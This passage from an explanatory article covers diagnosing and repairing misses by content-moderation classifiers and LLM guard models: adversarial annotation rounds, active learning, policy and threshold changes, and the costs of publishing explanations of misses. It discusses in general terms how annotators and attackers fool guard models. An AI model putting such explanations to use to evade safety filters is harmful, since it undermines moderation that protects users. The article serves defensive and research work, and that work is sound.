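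Veiled abuse remained hard to catch. The classifier in use missed 40.1% of it in the second round and 44.5% in the fourth, compared with about 18% of threats in both rounds. The annotators were getting better at fooling the classifier, so it may have improved even though these rates didn't fall.

### Active learning

Active learning uses the classifier to choose which inputs people should label next. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation system, drawing some inputs from real traffic at random, some that the classifier scored above a threshold, and some that it scored close to 0.5.

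One experiment compared active learning with random selection over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 inputs from a pool of 500,000 in each round. About 40% of the inputs chosen by active learning were harmful, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Depending on the category, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many harmful inputs for the same amount of labelling, and it improved the classifier more.

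This mainly helps with misses near the threshold and with rare kinds of harm. It does little for a veiled insult that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because only the random sample can include it. OpenAI's label audits had a similar gap. For each category, auditors checked 10 examples labelled harmful and 10 that the classifier scored above 50%. An insult that the annotator labelled harmless and the classifier scored below 50% would be in neither group.

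The researchers used templates to correct some known faults. An earlier version of the classifier had treated the mere mention of Black women as hateful, so they wrote sentences that applied the same negative description to a group of people or to an object. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.417 to 0.551 for hate but lowered it from 0.165 to 0.093 for extremely graphic violence, so developers should retest every category after repairing one.

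### Changing the policy or the threshold

If a guard model passes a message because its policy doesn't cover that kind of harm, adding a rule may be enough. With the rule "Do not express pleasure at a colleague's absence", the guard may flag the message about the nicer office, but it may also flag "It's so quiet here without you, enjoy your holiday!" *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which studies moderation with rules retrieved for each input, reports that such rules can trigger flags on harmless text.

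Adding examples to the policy carries a similar risk. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama 4 wrongly labelled 150 safe posts as rude when the instructions contained prototypical examples, and 291 when they instead contained what the paper calls contextual examples. For a Mistral model, the number rose from 59 to 198. The paper suggests the models were matching superficial words or images.

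Guards also don't always follow the rules they are given, and *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) attributes some misses to this. The developer may then have to train the guard on examples of the rule.

Lowering the threshold is the simplest way to catch harmful messages that score just under it, but it can also flag many more harmless ones. Karne raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. In a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, that increase would produce about 90,000 more false alarms. Even if the lower threshold caught all 1,000 harmful messages and the old one had caught none, there would be about 90 more false alarms for each additional harmful message caught.

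Lowering the threshold would hardly help with Han and Tsvetkov's veiled offences. Perspective gave them the same average score as the harmless posts, so a threshold low enough to catch most of them would probably flag a large share of the harmless posts too. But the researchers had selected veiled offences with low scores, so other misses may be easier to separate from harmless posts.

### Is it worth knowing the cause?

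To justify the time it takes, explaining misses should produce better training data than simpler ways of choosing the same number of examples. Han and Tsvetkov found some evidence that it does. With 2,000 posts to check, the gradient product raised recall on veiled offences to 37.5%, compared with 26.7% for ranking by training loss. Most of the advantage probably came from finding more wrong labels, 961 instead of 775. Selecting examples by Nejadgholi and colleagues' Degree of Explicitness also worked better than selecting them by low confidence, but the advantage disappeared with larger numbers of tweets.

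In Vidgen and colleagues' results, the classifier trained only on second-round data scored 30 points higher on the round 3 test and 22 points higher on the round 4 test than the one trained only on first-round data, even though the second round supplied fewer training messages (about 8,000, compared with about 8,900). Directing annotators to known causes of error may explain much of the difference. But the second round also contained edited pairs, like the later tests, and the annotators had more practice by then.

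None of these experiments compares training examples chosen to address a tested cause with the same number chosen at random from the same pool. A developer could do this by retraining one copy of a classifier on 1,000 messages that praise someone's absence, half of them harmless, and another copy on 1,000 random messages, also half harmless. The developer would set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, so that neither copy looks better just because it flags more messages, and then compare recall on new messages that praise someone's absence and on other veiled abuse.

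A classifier trained on some implicit hate may not recognise other implicit hate. Almohaimeed and colleagues trained classifiers on three specialised collections and tested each on the other two. One classifier caught 66% and 71% of the implicit hate, but another caught only 5% and 2%.

### Publishing explanations of misses

An explanation that helps a developer predict and repair a classifier's misses also helps people who want to evade it. Lee and colleagues list one of the field's open problems as defending against attacks that draw on interpretation research. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a way to diagnose gaps in chatbots' refusals, also acknowledges this dual use.

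Publishing one company's findings can still help others correct their own guard models, which often share the same weaknesses. Outside researchers also need details to check whether an explanation is right and whether a repair worked. Secrecy offers limited protection, since people can learn a filter's weaknesses by trying different messages. Vidgen and colleagues published their data and models for reasons like these. They thought misuse was unlikely because earlier research had already established the weaknesses they reported.

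But shared weaknesses are also a reason for caution, because an explanation of one guard's misses may help someone evade many others. A tested explanation saves an attacker from trial and error, which takes effort and can get an account banned. Repairs also take time and may be incomplete. After Han and Tsvetkov corrected every label, the student still missed 24% of veiled offences, so an explanation may still help an attacker after a developer announces a fix.

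Developers could publish the general cause of the misses, the miss rate before and after the repair, and the increase in false alarms, but share the exact messages and edits only with other developers and vetted researchers. They could also delay publication until they have repaired the classifier and warned others who may have the same problem.

The case for restricting an explanation is strongest when it amounts to a method anyone could apply, such as a way to disguise a dangerous request. The case is weaker when the explanation concerns everyday contempt. Han and Tsvetkov note that veiled offences are often unintentional, and someone who insults a colleague without realising it is not trying to evade the filter.
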